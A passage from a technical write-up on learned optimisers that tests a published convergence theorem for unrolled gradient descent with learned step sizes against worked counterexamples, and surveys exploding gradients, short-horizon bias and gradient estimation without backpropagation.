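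Suppose that each training step so far has multiplied the loss by at most 1 − ηc. The length of the residual then falls by a factor of u = √(1 − ηc) or better at each step. If its length before training was R₀, the layer has moved by at most

ηAR₀(1 + u + u² + …) = ηAR₀/(1 − u).

Since 1 − u² = ηc, we have 1/(1 − u) = (1 + u)/(ηc) ≤ 2/(ηc), and therefore

total movement ≤ 2AR₀/c.

The learning rate cancels because making it ten times smaller makes each step ten times shorter, but the loss then takes ten times as many steps to fall. With A = 2, R₀ = 1 and c = 0.5, for example, the layer moves by at most 8.

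If 2AR₀/c is below the allowance, the layer's norm is still within its bound after the next step. One of the four conditions on α₀ is this requirement, except that the paper omits the factor of 2. Two others keep the hidden layer's outputs from changing by more than α₀/2, so c remains valid for the next step. The loss then falls by the required factor again, and the induction continues.

If the movement bound is too large, a smaller learning rate cannot make the proof work. Allowing the weights to move further may not help either, because it raises A and lowers the guaranteed slope of the sigmoid, which lowers c.

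The induction also depends on the loss falling geometrically. If the loss fell only like 1/k, the residual would fall like 1/√k, and the bounds on the individual steps would sum to infinity.

### A solver whose weight must go to infinity

Some solvers cannot reach zero loss while satisfying the bounded-weight assumption. One example is again the one-weight solver with its minimum at 1, β = 2 and T = 3. Its first step multiplies the error by 1 − σ(−w), which is positive for every w, and later steps never remove the error completely. The training loss is therefore always positive and approaches zero only as w goes to minus infinity. If |w| ≤ 5, the loss stays above 0.0000013.

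We can also work out how quickly training proceeds. When w is very negative, the first step reduces the error to about eʷ and the next two roughly halve it each time, so the loss is about e²ʷ/32. Its derivative with respect to w is then about twice the loss. A training step lowers w by about 2η times the loss, and this reduces the loss by about 4η times its square. After many steps,

loss ≈ 1/(4ηk) and w ≈ −½ ln(ηk/8).

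With η = 1, training takes about 250,000 steps to reach a loss of 10⁻⁶ and ten times as many to reach 10⁻⁷. Training succeeds in the sense that the loss tends to zero, but the convergence is not linear and w does not stay bounded.

This follows from the tangent kernel, which for one output and one weight is the squared derivative of x₃ with respect to w. The kernel is 0.012 at w = 0 and 0.0004 at w = −2, and it tends to zero as training continues. The loss therefore satisfies the PL inequality on any bounded range of w, but the constant gets worse as the range grows.

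The theorem of Song and colleagues does not contradict this example, because its conditions fail here. The solver has no hidden layer, so α₀ is 0.25, the size of the gradient it receives as input at its last step. The first condition alone requires α₀ to be at least 48.

### Where the proof finds its progress

To see how the proof obtains the constant c, write X_T and X_T′ for the final points before and after one training step. Expanding the square gives

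F(X_T′) = F(X_T) + ⟨M(X_T′ − X_T), MX_T − Y⟩ + ½‖M(X_T′ − X_T)‖².

The last term measures overshoot. The semi-smoothness and gradient bounds together limit it to a constant times η²F(X_T). The middle term must be negative and larger in magnitude than the last term.

Song and colleagues find the negative part by introducing an intermediate point, Z, which is the solver's output when it uses the old weights throughout, except for the new output layer in the last step. The difference between Z and X_T is the effect of the output layer on that one step. The proof gets its guaranteed decrease from this effect and treats all other effects of training as potentially harmful, though many of them may help in practice.

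The proof has a gap here because its lower bound (Corollary A.11) leaves out the squared gradient at X_{T−1}. Changing a coordinate's last step size moves the final point in proportion to that coordinate of the gradient. The derivative with respect to the output weights contains the same gradient, so the decrease is proportional to its square. For the one-weight solver at w = 0, this gradient is −0.25, so the bound is 16 times too large, and the discrepancy grows as training improves the solver.

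With the factor restored, proving a linear rate this way would require every entry of the gradient at X_{T−1} to stay bounded away from zero. The solver would have to be far from the solution in every coordinate before its last step, then reach the solution in that step. If the last step removes only a fixed fraction of the error, the factor shrinks along with the loss. The decrease per training step is then roughly proportional to the square of the loss, which gives the 1/k rate of the one-weight solver.

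The printed limit on the learning rate is also too high. To control the overshoot, the proof needs η to shrink in proportion to the semi-smoothness constant, which grows faster than exponentially with T, but most of that constant cancels in the printed formula. For the one-weight solver with |w| ≤ 1 and T = 10, the printed limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, while the last lines of the proof require a limit of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Two of the conditions on α₀ also differ from what the proof uses. One has a minus sign where the proof needs a plus, and the other omits the product of the hidden layers' norm bounds, which makes it look much easier to meet.

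In the experiments, training was far less sensitive to the learning rate than the theorem suggests. With T = 100, Song and colleagues report similar convergence for learning rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷. The theorem's convergence rate is proportional to the learning rate η, so the number of training steps it predicts varies by a factor of about 10,000 over this range. A smaller test with T = 20 fits the theory better. Training was unstable at a learning rate of 10⁻³, and it was slower at rates below the top of the stable range. These results show that the solvers can be trained, but not that they train for the reason given in the proof.

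### Multiplying the training rate by gradient descent's rate

The theorem describes progress in training steps k, whereas a user cares about inner steps T. Song and colleagues connect the two with an argument they call alignment. Let rₖ be the factor by which k training steps have reduced the loss. Before training, the model is gradient descent, so its loss after T inner steps is at most (β/T)‖X₀ − X*‖², where X* is a solution. Multiplying the two bounds gives

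F(X_Tᵏ) ≤ rₖ(β/T)‖X₀ − X*‖².

They conclude that training improves the convergence of gradient descent, with a rate of at least 1/T.

The multiplication is valid for each fixed T, but rₖ also depends on T because each T requires its own network and training run. The formula therefore does not describe how one trained solver's error falls as it takes more steps. The learning rate that the proof allows and the constant δ₄ both shrink at least exponentially as T grows. Unless α₀ grows enough to compensate, the guaranteed improvement from a fixed number of training steps also shrinks, and rₖ approaches 1.

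The 1/T bound is also a weak starting point, since gradient descent converges linearly on these problems. The alignment argument works equally well with the linear bound:

F(X_Tᵏ) ≤ rₖ(1 − β₀/β)²ᵀ F(X₀).

For the earlier Gaussian matrices, with 400 equations and 512 unknowns, the aligned 1/T bound at T = 1,000 would match the linear bound for untrained gradient descent only if training reduced the loss more than 60-fold.

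Training contributes the factor rₖ, whichever bound we use. Because the model starts as gradient descent, a single successful training step is enough for the trained solver to beat gradient descent on its training problems at step T. The claim that rₖ tends to zero is stronger, because it means that a solver with capped steps can solve every training problem almost exactly in T steps.

This is impossible for some problems. Let f(x) = ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(2x₂ − 1)², where x has a third unknown that does not appear in f. Then β = 4, and the problem has more unknowns than equations and independent rows. A capped step moves x₁ by less than half its distance from the minimum. After three steps from zero, more than an eighth of the error in x₁ remains, whatever the weights, so the training loss cannot approach zero. A correct theorem must therefore exclude this problem through its other conditions.

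The measured improvement is smaller than a factor that tends to zero would give. Song and colleagues put the gain over gradient descent at "over 50%" in the abstract and "up to" 50% in the introduction. For Gaussian matrices of the size above, gradient descent would need roughly 40 more steps to halve the objective it reaches after 100 steps. Whether the learned solver is worth using therefore depends on how much computation its network needs at each step.

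### Other proofs that training succeeds

Training has a much simpler proof if the solver learns a single step size s and uses it at every step. On least squares, the training loss after T steps is

F(s) = ½ Σ cᵢ(1 − sλᵢ)²ᵀ,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ and the cᵢ are the squared components of the initial residual. Each term is an even power of a linear function of s, so F is convex, and gradient descent on s finds the best value if its learning rate is small enough. The proof requires neither a wide network nor zero loss. For example, take f(x) = ½(x₁² + 4x₂²), starting from (1, 1) with T = 3. Training raises s from 0.25 to about 0.34 and reduces the final objective from 0.089 to 0.046.

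How small the learning rate must be depends on the starting point. With λ = 1 and T = 100, a step size of 3 makes the loss proportional to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, and its derivative is even larger. The loss is also no longer convex once two steps have separate step sizes. With λ = 1 and T = 2, it is proportional to (1 − s₁)²(1 − s₂)², although all its minima are global.

Shlezinger and colleagues describe training guarantees as relatively scarce for networks with many more weights, and they give two examples, both from sparse recovery. The first, *Optimization Guarantees of Unfolded ISTA and ADMM Networks With Smooth Soft Thresholding* by Shah and colleagues, also uses NTK analysis. It studies unfolded versions of ISTA and of ADMM, which splits a problem into simpler parts and solves them in turn. The weights start as independent Gaussians, and the layers must be wide enough relative to the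 signal length. If the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is positive at the start, then with high probability the training loss satisfies the PL inequality in a ball around the initial weights.

This alone does not guarantee that the ball contains weights with zero loss. Shah and colleagues show that it does if the number of training samples is below a threshold that depends on the architecture. Gradient descent then converges to such weights at a linear rate. The threshold gives an explicit condition under which the model can fit all its training problems, which the proof for capped step sizes leaves to its conditions on α₀. The layers of unfolded ISTA contain learned matrices, and no cap ties their updates to a gradient step. This gives them more freedom to fit the data, but the solver loses the guarantee that its objective never rises.

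Shah and colleagues also compared unfolded networks with ordinary feedforward networks that had the same number of parameters. The unfolded networks could fit more training samples exactly, both in theory and in experiments. Shlezinger and colleagues note that this suggests the architecture suits sparse recovery. But fitting more training samples exactly does not by itself show that the solver will recover new signals.

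Karan and colleagues (2024) proved a result that does cover new signals, for an unrolled version of approximate message passing (AMP). AMP is an iterative method for sparse recovery that, like ISTA, alternates a linear step with a function applied to each entry. In the unrolled version, this function, called the denoiser, is a small two-layer network. Training fits only the denoiser, and the linear steps keep their classical form. The best denoiser computes the average value of an entry given its noisy estimate, which requires knowing the distribution of the signal's entries. AMP with this denoiser is called Bayes-AMP, and it is optimal among a broad class of algorithms.

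Shlezinger and colleagues report that Karan and colleagues showed that, after enough steps of online gradient descent, the learned network's expected error comes within any chosen tolerance of Bayes-AMP's. Online training uses fresh samples, so the result concerns the distribution of signals rather than a fixed training set. Bayes-AMP is the best known method of its type, which makes it a more demanding standard than the solver's own starting point.

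The proof depends heavily on the structure of the problem, since the entries of the signal must be independent. In large problems, AMP then makes the entries of each estimate behave as if they were independent draws from one distribution, so learning the solver reduces to learning functions of a single number. Learning the step sizes in Song and colleagues' model does not reduce in this way, because each step size changes the gradient that every other coordinate receives at the next step.

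## Checking whether a training theorem applies to a given model

The theorem of Song and colleagues covers a trained solver only if the solver meets four lower bounds on α₀ and two upper limits on the learning rate. These conditions contain about a dozen constants, and several of the constants depend on one another, so it is hard to tell by reading whether any solver qualifies. Putting in numbers is a quick way to find out, and the same procedure works for other training theorems:

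1. Choose the easiest problem that the theorem allows and work out every constant for it.
2. For each quantity that has to be large, find the largest value it can take. The lemmas in the proof often give one.
3. If a condition fails, change what the designer controls, such as the initial weights or the scale of the data, and recompute everything that depends on it.
4. If all the conditions hold, look for a limit on the loss that no weights can beat, and compare it with the theorem's conclusion.
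5. Compare the promised rate with an actual training run.

### An easy problem with two inner steps

A three-layer solver might, for example, run T = 2 inner steps from zero on a problem with β = β₀ = 1 and ‖Y‖ = ‖MᵀY‖ = 1. Because β = β₀ = 1, MMᵀ is the identity, so gradient descent with step size 1/β reaches the minimum in one step. The loss is zero before training starts.

Suppose both hidden layers start with norm 1. Song and colleagues allow each layer to move by 1, so the norm bounds are 2 for each hidden layer and 1 for the output layer, which starts at zero. The product of the three bounds, Θ, is 4. The constant δ₃ is 5, so the proof bounds the sigmoid's input by δ₃Θ = 20. This guarantees only that the sigmoid's slope is at least δ₄ = σ(20)(1 − σ(20)), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

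Condition 13c is the one that keeps the weights bounded. For a solver that starts at zero, it requires

α₀² ≥ (Θ/(C_ℓλ_ℓ)) · (β²√β/(8β₀²)) · (2T + 1)‖Y‖ · S/δ₄² for every layer ℓ.

Here C_ℓ is the layer's allowance, λ_ℓ is its norm bound, and S is a sum with one term per inner step. In this example, S = 1 + 15 = 16. The output layer gives the strictest requirement, 40/δ₄², or about 9 × 10¹⁸.

α₀ cannot be nearly that large. It is the smallest singular value of the last hidden layer's outputs, so it cannot exceed their norm. Lemma A.5 bounds that norm by δ₃ times the product of the hidden layers' bounds, which is 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. So α₀² is at most 400, and the condition fails by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶. Condition 13a fails as well, though by much less, because it requires α₀ to be at least 32.

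The requirement in 13c is stricter for harder problems because it grows with β/β₀ and with T. Increasing T also raises the bound on the sigmoid's input, which enters the requirement through an exponential.

### What larger initial weights do

Song and colleagues propose multiplying the initial hidden weights by the expansion coefficient e. This raises α₀, but it also raises Θ, and 1/δ₄² grows like exp(2δ₃Θ). If each hidden layer in the example starts with norm e, its bound is e + 1, and the numbers are as follows.

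| e | 13c requires α₀² to be at least | Lemma A.5 limits α₀² to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 400 |
| 2 | 1 × 10⁴¹ | 2,025 |
| 5 | 8 × 10¹⁵⁸ | 32,400 |

In Appendix B, Song and colleagues claim that a large enough e satisfies 13c. They define δ₅ = 1/δ₄² and acknowledge that it can tend to infinity as e grows, but argue that the required e is finite, so δ₅ is also finite and can be treated as a constant. This argument is circular because the final formula for the required e depends on δ₅, which itself depends on e. In the example, e² would have to exceed a multiple of exp(10(e + 1)²), and no e satisfies this condition.

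The argument for condition 13b has a further problem, even if we accept δ₅ as a constant. It relies on α₀ growing like e to the power (T − 1)(L − 1), which is e¹⁹⁸ for three layers and T = 100. But the output layer starts at zero, so the untrained solver follows the same path as gradient descent whatever the value of e. Multiplying two hidden layers by e therefore multiplies α₀ by exactly e². The derivation gets the larger power by omitting a factor equal to the norm of the initial output layer, which is zero. With the correct power, the left side of 13b grows like e⁴, while Song and colleagues put the growth of the right side at e²⁰².

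A wider network would not help either, because the limit in Lemma A.5 depends on the layers' norms, not their width. Song and colleagues note that some earlier proofs need a width proportional to the cube of the number of training inputs. Each coordinate counts as an input here, so under those proofs their main experiment would need about 10¹¹ units. They accept a small learning rate instead, but as the previous section showed, that cannot make up for a failed condition.

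### A problem that meets the printed conditions

The remaining choice is the scale of the data. Multiplying Y by a small number s shrinks the solutions and all the gradient descent steps by the same factor, so the problem is no easier or harder, but some of the printed conditions become easier to meet. Both α₀ and the bound in 13a shrink in proportion to s, so scaling does not affect 13a. The lower bounds that 13b, 13c and 13d place on α₀ shrink faster, roughly like s², s^1.5 and s^(4/3), so these three conditions hold for small enough s.

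A small case can therefore test the theorem's conclusion. Let M = (1, −1)/√2 and Y = 0.001, with a single inner step from zero. Suppose the designer uses β = 4. The true smoothness constant is 1, but the theorem only requires β to be an upper bound on it. The network has one hidden layer with two units, which apply weights −1/√2 and 1/√2 to the gradient. The gradient is negative in one coordinate and positive in the other, so each coordinate activates a different unit, and α₀ = 0.0005.

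With allowances of 1, the norm bounds are 2 and 1. Conditions 13a and 13d then require only that α₀ ≥ 0. Condition 13b requires α₀² ≥ 8 × 10⁻¹¹, and 13c requires α₀² ≥ 9.6 × 10⁻⁸. Here α₀² is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so all four conditions hold and the theorem guarantees that the training loss tends to zero.

No weights can achieve this. The residual r = MX − Y changes in one step according to

rₜ = (I − MD(Pₜ)Mᵀ/β) rₜ₋₁.

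Every step size in Pₜ is below 2, so the matrix MD(Pₜ)Mᵀ/β multiplies the length of a vector by at most 2‖MMᵀ‖/β. This factor is at most ½ when β is at least 4‖MMᵀ‖. Each step then leaves the residual at least half as long as before, and the objective at least a quarter as large. After T steps, at least 4⁻ᵀ of the initial objective remains for any choice of weights.

In the example, untrained gradient descent leaves 56% of the initial objective and the best possible weights leave 25%, so training can reduce the loss by at most 56% from its untrained value. A learning rate of 10⁷ is within both printed limits because the data are so small. At that rate, the theorem's bound falls below the lowest achievable loss after five training steps. If we replace δ₄ with δ₄², as the last line of the proof requires, this takes 21 steps.

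So the theorem is false as printed. Choosing the tightest possible β does not always remove the obstacle. In the previous section's problem, β equals the true smoothness constant, but more than an eighth of one coordinate's error must remain after three steps.

### Restoring the missing gradient

The error comes from the gap described in the previous section. In Appendix A.6, the bound on the guaranteed decrease uses β₀ instead of the squared gradient at X_{T−1}. In the example just given, β₀ is 1 and the squared gradient in each coordinate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the proof overstates the decrease by a factor of two million.

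We can put the gradient back and test condition 13c again. Let γ be the size of the smallest entry of the gradient at X_{T−1}. The correction replaces β₀² in the condition by β₀γ². Lemma A.5 limits α₀ as before. Because the objective never rises, γ is at most √β‖Y‖. Write z for δ₃Θ, the bound on the sigmoid's input, so that 1/δ₄² is at least exp(2z). Substituting these limits, and keeping only the last term of S, leaves

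z ≥ ((4T² − 1)/8) · √(β/β₀) · exp(2z).

This is impossible, since exp(2z) is more than 5z for every positive z and the factors in front of it are at least 3/8. The corrected condition therefore fails for any solver that starts at zero, whatever the data, initial weights, allowances and T. The scale of the data no longer matters, as one would expect of a sound condition.

A proof with tighter constants might avoid this contradiction, but it would still have to either drop the claim that the loss tends to zero on every problem or assume that the capped solver can reach zero loss.

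These formulas come from the October 2025 version of the paper. Song and colleagues posted another revision in December 2025, and its abstract still presents the proof of training convergence. Anyone relying on the theorem should check the December revision for changes to the four conditions and to the bound in Appendix A.6.

### Two units in the first layer

All the conditions assume that α₀ is positive. The second layer in the main experiment has one unit per coordinate, which is just wide enough for this. However, Song and colleagues report that the first layer has only two units, and the layers have no bias terms.

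Each coordinate enters the network as a pair of numbers, its current value and its gradient. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, so there are three cases:

- If both units are off, the coordinate's output is zero in every later hidden layer, and α₀ = 0.
- If only one unit is on, the first layer's output is a positive multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Without biases, later ReLU layers preserve positive multiples. Two coordinates with the same single unit on therefore get parallel outputs, and again α₀ = 0.
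- If both units are on, the outputs can point in many directions, and the second layer can separate them.

α₀ can therefore be positive only if both units are on for all but at most two of the 5,120 coordinates. Random data make this practically impossible. Changing the sign of a column of M changes the sign of both numbers in the corresponding pair. If the columns of M have symmetric random signs, as Gaussian columns do, each pair is as likely to appear with one sign as with the other, and both units can be on for at most one of the two. The chance that nearly all coordinates pass is below one in 10¹⁵⁰⁰. In the reported experiment α₀ was thus almost certainly zero, and the theorem's rate was no progress at all.

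Appendix B gets a positive value by treating the ReLU layers as ordinary matrices and multiplying smallest singular values. A purely linear network with two inputs is a counterexample to this argument, because its outputs for 5,120 coordinates form a matrix of rank at most two.

Designers can avoid exact zeros by widening the first layer or adding biases. But two coordinates with almost the same ratio of gradient to position would still get almost parallel outputs, so with thousands of coordinates α₀ would probably be very small. It is easy to compute α₀ before training, and Song and colleagues have published their code.

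### How training went in practice

The solvers trained well even though the theorem does not cover them. In the main experiment, Song and colleagues used ten least-squares problems, each with 512 unknowns and 400 equations, and unrolled T = 100 steps. They trained with stochastic gradient descent for 400 epochs, varying the learning rate and the number of inner steps. Every configuration they tested converged, while the earlier learned optimisers they used for comparison became unstable in some settings. The best solvers reached an objective about 50% below that of gradient descent.

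The theorem could not have predicted this speed even if its conditions held. If the entries of M and Y are independent standard Gaussians, ‖MᵀY‖ is about 1,400 for the ten problems together, δ₃ is about 285,000, and δ₄ is below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The proof would then guarantee that the loss halves only after a number of training steps with more than 240,000 digits.

A smaller set of experiments varied e and the learning rate, using 32 problems with 32 unknowns, T = 20 and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The main text gives 20 equations per problem, but the appendix and Song and colleagues' slides give 25. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the improvement over gradient descent grew steadily with e. Song and colleagues take this as support for their choice of initial weights, but the theorem's rate contains the factor δ₄, which falls so steeply as e grows that the theorem implies slower training.

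A simpler explanation is that a larger e acts like a larger learning rate. With two hidden layers, the hidden outputs grow like e². The gradient for the output layer is proportional to these outputs, and the resulting change in the sigmoid's input is proportional to them again. So in the first training step, multiplying the hidden weights by e has exactly the same effect on the solver as multiplying the learning rate by e⁴. For e = 50 this factor is 6.25 million, so a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ acts like one of about 0.6. This may also be why the main experiment gave similar results at such different learning rates. If e was large there, even the smallest rate could have changed the step sizes a lot.

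Song and colleagues also derive that a larger e requires a smaller learning rate, which would also follow from this explanation. The ablations do not show this relationship clearly. With e = 25, training was unstable at learning rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, but with e = 100 it worked well at 10⁻⁴. In another test, e = 25 was the best choice at 10⁻³, although that combination had been unstable in the first test. More runs with different random starts would help to separate a real pattern from chance.

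Further experiments went well outside the theorem's assumptions. In one, 2,048 problems shared a network whose second layer had 20 units, while the theorem requires at least one unit per coordinate, or more than a million. With e = 100 and a learning rate of 0.001, the training loss still fell quickly. An adapted version of LISTA-CPSS trained more slowly and did worse than gradient descent. This is weak evidence about LISTA-CPSS, because its designers built it for sparse signals with known answers and a fixed matrix, and the experiment had none of these.

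In another test, the learned solver trained a small image classifier on 200 handwritten digits, using a non-quadratic loss. It reached a loss of 0.00012 in 100 steps, while gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reached 0.00029 after 10,000 steps. Over-parameterisation cannot explain why the 20-unit network succeeded, and it may not explain the success in the main experiment either.

The reported gain needs a stronger comparison to show that learning was worthwhile. Gradient descent in these tests uses a step size of 1/β, while the cap lets the learned solver take steps almost twice as large. For Gaussian matrices with 400 rows and 512 columns, we can calculate from the known eigenvalue distribution that a constant step size of 1.9/β would make the objective about 75% lower after 100 steps than 1/β would. If the experiment's matrices were of this kind and its β was tight, gradient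 descent with this larger step size would beat the trained solver's 50% without any training.

The wide network also requires a lot of computation. Its layers have 2, 5,120 and 1 units, so it performs about 15,000 multiplications per coordinate, or 7.9 million per step for a problem with 512 unknowns. Computing the gradient takes about 410,000. One learned step therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 20 steps of gradient descent. The 20-unit network, which the theorem excludes, is more practical because it adds only about 8% to the arithmetic of a gradient step.

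### The value of starting as gradient descent

One part of the argument does not need any of the conditions on α₀. The untrained solver is gradient descent, so a designer who records the loss during training and keeps the best weights gets a solver at least as good as gradient descent at step T on the training problems. This holds for any width, any e and any learning rate.

A small enough first training step also makes the solver strictly better, unless the derivative of the loss is zero. The simplified derivative that Song and colleagues use in training ignores how each point affects later step sizes. That effect is proportional to the output weights, which start at zero, so the simplified derivative is exact for the first training step. It is not guaranteed to be exact for later ones, which is a reason to keep the best weights rather than the last ones.

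The proof helps to explain another advantage of the zero output layer. The sigmoid's slope is greatest when its input is zero, so the step sizes respond most strongly to training at the start. In the one-weight solver that began at w = 10, the sigmoid was so flat that training hardly moved the weight. The proof allows for this danger through δ₄, but it uses a worst-case bound on the sigmoid's input, which a designer could instead measure during training. Recording the sigmoid's slope, the movement of each layer and the fall in the loss can show whether a particular run is slowing down because the step sizes have reached the ends of their range.

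## Training through many steps: unstable gradients and short horizons

Training can also fail when the step sizes are well inside their range. The derivative used in training is computed through every inner step, and over 100 steps it can overflow or shrink to zero. Designers respond by simplifying the derivative or changing the loss, and both affect which convergence theorems still apply.

### Why long products explode or vanish

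The training gradient contains the product of the matrices ∂Xⱼ/∂Xⱼ₋₁ for all steps j after step t. These matrices, the step Jacobians, describe how a small change in the point before a step alters the point after it. For learned step sizes on least squares, Song and colleagues derive a Jacobian with three terms:

∂Xⱼ/∂Xⱼ₋₁ = I − D(Pⱼ)MᵀM/β − (1/β) D(∇F(Xⱼ₋₁)) ∂Pⱼ/∂Xⱼ₋₁

Fixed step sizes would give only the first two. The third appears because the network takes the current point as input, so moving the point also changes the step sizes.

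Gradients can vanish and explode in the same solver at the same time. In the two-coordinate example from the opening section, with curvatures 1 and 4 and an uncapped step size of 0.97, each step multiplies a change in the flat coordinate by 0.03 and a change in the steep one by −2.9. Over 99 steps, the first product falls below 10⁻¹⁵² and the second grows to about 3.5 × 10⁴⁵ in magnitude. In single-precision arithmetic, the first rounds to zero after 30 steps and the second overflows after 84.

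That solver diverges, but gradients can explode even when the solver's path stays bounded. Let f(x) = (4/3)x³ − (3/2)x², which has a minimum at x = ¾. With a step size of 1, gradient descent becomes x → 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. A point that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, but a small change in it typically doubles at every step. After 50 steps the derivative is around 10¹⁵. This derivative is correct but useless for training, because it predicts the loss only for changes smaller than about 10⁻¹⁵. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and Schoenholz (2021) describe chaos as a common cause of failure when people differentiate through repeated steps, and their examples include learned optimisers.

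### A sweep of unroll length against learning rate

Song and colleagues looked for this instability in two earlier designs: Liu and colleagues' model, which learns step sizes and momentum, and the sparse-recovery network LISTA-CPSS. They trained each on ten random problems for 400 epochs, with up to 100 inner steps and several learning rates. Both designs converged poorly at low learning rates and became unstable at high ones. Some configurations overflowed, which Song and colleagues attribute to gradient explosion at the first training step. In their slides, they add that longer unrolls need smaller learning rates, and that larger rates help until training explodes.

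The first gradient does not depend on the learning rate, so if a configuration overflows only at high rates, its first gradient must have been finite and the update based on it caused the overflow. The poor results at low rates are weaker evidence of a fault, because any slow training run would do worse under a fixed budget of 400 epochs. LISTA-CPSS was again outside its usual conditions, and its original training scheme also adds one layer at a time.

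Their own solver converged in every configuration of a similar sweep, although it too became unstable at some high learning rates in the smaller tests described earlier. The cap on its step sizes partly explains why it did better, and this explanation doesn't require a theorem about wide networks. The objective never rises during a run, so the training loss cannot exceed its value at the starting point, even if an update badly damages the weights.

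### Detaching the network's inputs

The rest of the explanation concerns the gradient. Treating the network's inputs as constants, as Song and colleagues do when they differentiate, is called detaching them, and it removes the third term of the Jacobian. The remaining factors satisfy

M(I − D(P)MᵀM/β) = (I − MD(P)Mᵀ/β)M.

If every step size is between 0 and 2, the bracketed matrix on the right never lengthens a vector. The derivative of the loss at the final point is r_TᵀM, where r_T is the final residual. Moving M past each factor in turn shows that the gradient reaching any earlier step has length at most √β‖r_T‖, regardless of the number of steps between them. Detaching therefore prevents this product from growing exponentially for a capped solver on least squares. The argument does not cover learned momentum or the free matrices of LISTA-CPSS.

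The full Jacobian can exceed 1. In the one-weight solver, it reaches 1.10 when w times the gradient is −2.4, while the detached Jacobian always stays below 1.

With detaching, training no longer follows the true gradient. For the one-weight solver at w = −2 with T = 3, the true derivative of the final point is −0.0202, while detaching gives −0.0243. The detached value has the right sign but is 20% too large in magnitude, which a change of learning rate could correct.

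In a second example, training with the detached gradient can raise the loss. Take f(x) = ½(x₁² + 4x₂²), start at (1, 1) and run two steps, with step size (2/β)σ(wgᵢ) for coordinate i, where gᵢ is its gradient and β = 4. Raising w speeds up the flat coordinate but makes the steep one overshoot. The loss is lowest at w ≈ 0.168, but the detached derivative reaches zero only at w ≈ 0.183. Between those values, every small training step raises the loss. The final loss is only 0.2% above the best, but any theorem guaranteeing that the loss falls under detached training has to exclude this case. Song and colleagues use the detached gradient in both their proof and their experiments.

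### Short-horizon bias

A designer can avoid long products by training on short runs. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* why this can produce a poor optimiser when gradients are noisy. Lowering the learning rate quickly reduces the noise in steep directions, so it looks good over a few steps, but progress in flat directions needs a high rate for a long time.

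Suppose gradient descent starts at (1, 10) on the loss ½(x₁² + 0.01x₂²), with noise of variance 1 in the first coordinate's gradient. A greedy schedule picks each learning rate to minimise the expected loss one step ahead. After ten steps its expected loss is 0.53, compared with 0.62 for a constant rate of ½. But the greedy rate soon falls to about 0.02, and after 1,000 steps the expected loss is still about 0.34. Holding the rate at ½ for 900 steps and then lowering it over the last 100 gives 0.005.

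Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions. After 250 steps, the loss was 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the whole run, 42.19 with a fixed learning rate and momentum, and 63.86 with the greedy schedule. They also tuned a decaying learning rate for a small classifier of handwritten digits. After 20,000 training steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps left a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the schedule tuned for 20,000.

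Removing the noise from the short trial runs did not help. When Wu and colleagues adapted the learning rate by looking five steps ahead on a single batch of data, it grew so large that training became unstable.

Greedy choices of learning rate and momentum are optimal on quadratics without noise, but this result does not extend to solvers that learn only step sizes, such as those in most of the theorems above. For example, on the earlier objective ½(x₁² + 4x₂²), starting from (1, 1), the greedy step sizes are 0.26 and 0.85, which leave an objective of 0.031. Step sizes of 0.25 and 1 reach the minimum exactly in two steps, although 0.25 is not the best single first step.

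### Truncated derivatives and estimates without backpropagation

Another option is to run the solver for many steps but differentiate through only a short segment, treating the point at the start of the segment as a constant. This truncation ignores how the weights affected earlier steps. For the one-weight solver at w = 0 with T = 3, differentiating through the last step alone gives −0.0156, or 14% of the full derivative of −0.109.

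Whether truncation makes the derivative more accurate depends on the target derivative. Mehmood and colleagues show that leaving out the early iterations can reduce the error and save memory, but they measure error against the derivative of the exact solution. In the one-weight problem, that derivative is zero because the solution does not depend on w. The truncated value is more accurate by this measure, but training with the exact value of zero would not improve the solver.

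Cutting the derivative between all steps can also make the gradient less accurate over long runs. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) studies networks trained together with physics simulators and reports that the full gradient explodes over long horizons in chaotic systems. With the cuts, the gradient grows only linearly with the number of steps, but its error grows quadratically.

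Researchers training general-purpose learned optimisers have largely stopped using backpropagation. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, credit *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) with the diagnosis that exploding and vanishing gradients make long unrolls too noisy. The alternative is evolution strategies, which add a random perturbation ε to the weights W, run the solver with W + ε and W − ε, and multiply the difference in loss by ε/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of each entry of ε. Averaging the results over many perturbations estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the expected loss at W + ε. Smoothing averages out the tiny rises and falls that make the gradient of a chaotic loss impossible to follow.

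Waiting for a full run before each update is slow, and applying the method separately to short segments brings back the truncation error. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol et al., 2021) solves both problems by multiplying each segment's loss difference by the sum of all perturbations since the run began. The sum accounts for how earlier perturbations affect the current point, so the estimate is unbiased for the smoothed loss. However, its variance can increase with the number of segments. The derivation also assumes that the weights stay fixed throughout a run, but in practice training updates them after each segment.

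This method, PES, is still in use. *Celo2* (2026) describes training that updates the optimiser after every segment, and Huang and colleagues use 50-step segments, which allows 200 updates in a 10,000-step run.

A common way of choosing run lengths still favours early steps, because it makes every doubling of length equally likely. If lengths range from 100 to 10,000 steps, half of the runs end before step 1,000 and only 15% pass step 5,000. Huang and colleagues therefore save the point with the lowest loss in each run and often start the next run from there. When they did this aggressively, the gradients became larger and noisier, and training could collapse.

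A hand-designed optimiser can stabilise training by acting as a guide. At first, the run follows the guide's steps, and the learned optimiser only has to imitate their direction and size. The learned optimiser then gradually takes over, and the loss changes from imitation to performance on the task. By the end, the guide no longer constrains the learned updates, so this schedule stabilises training without giving the finished optimiser a convergence guarantee.

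### Saving memory

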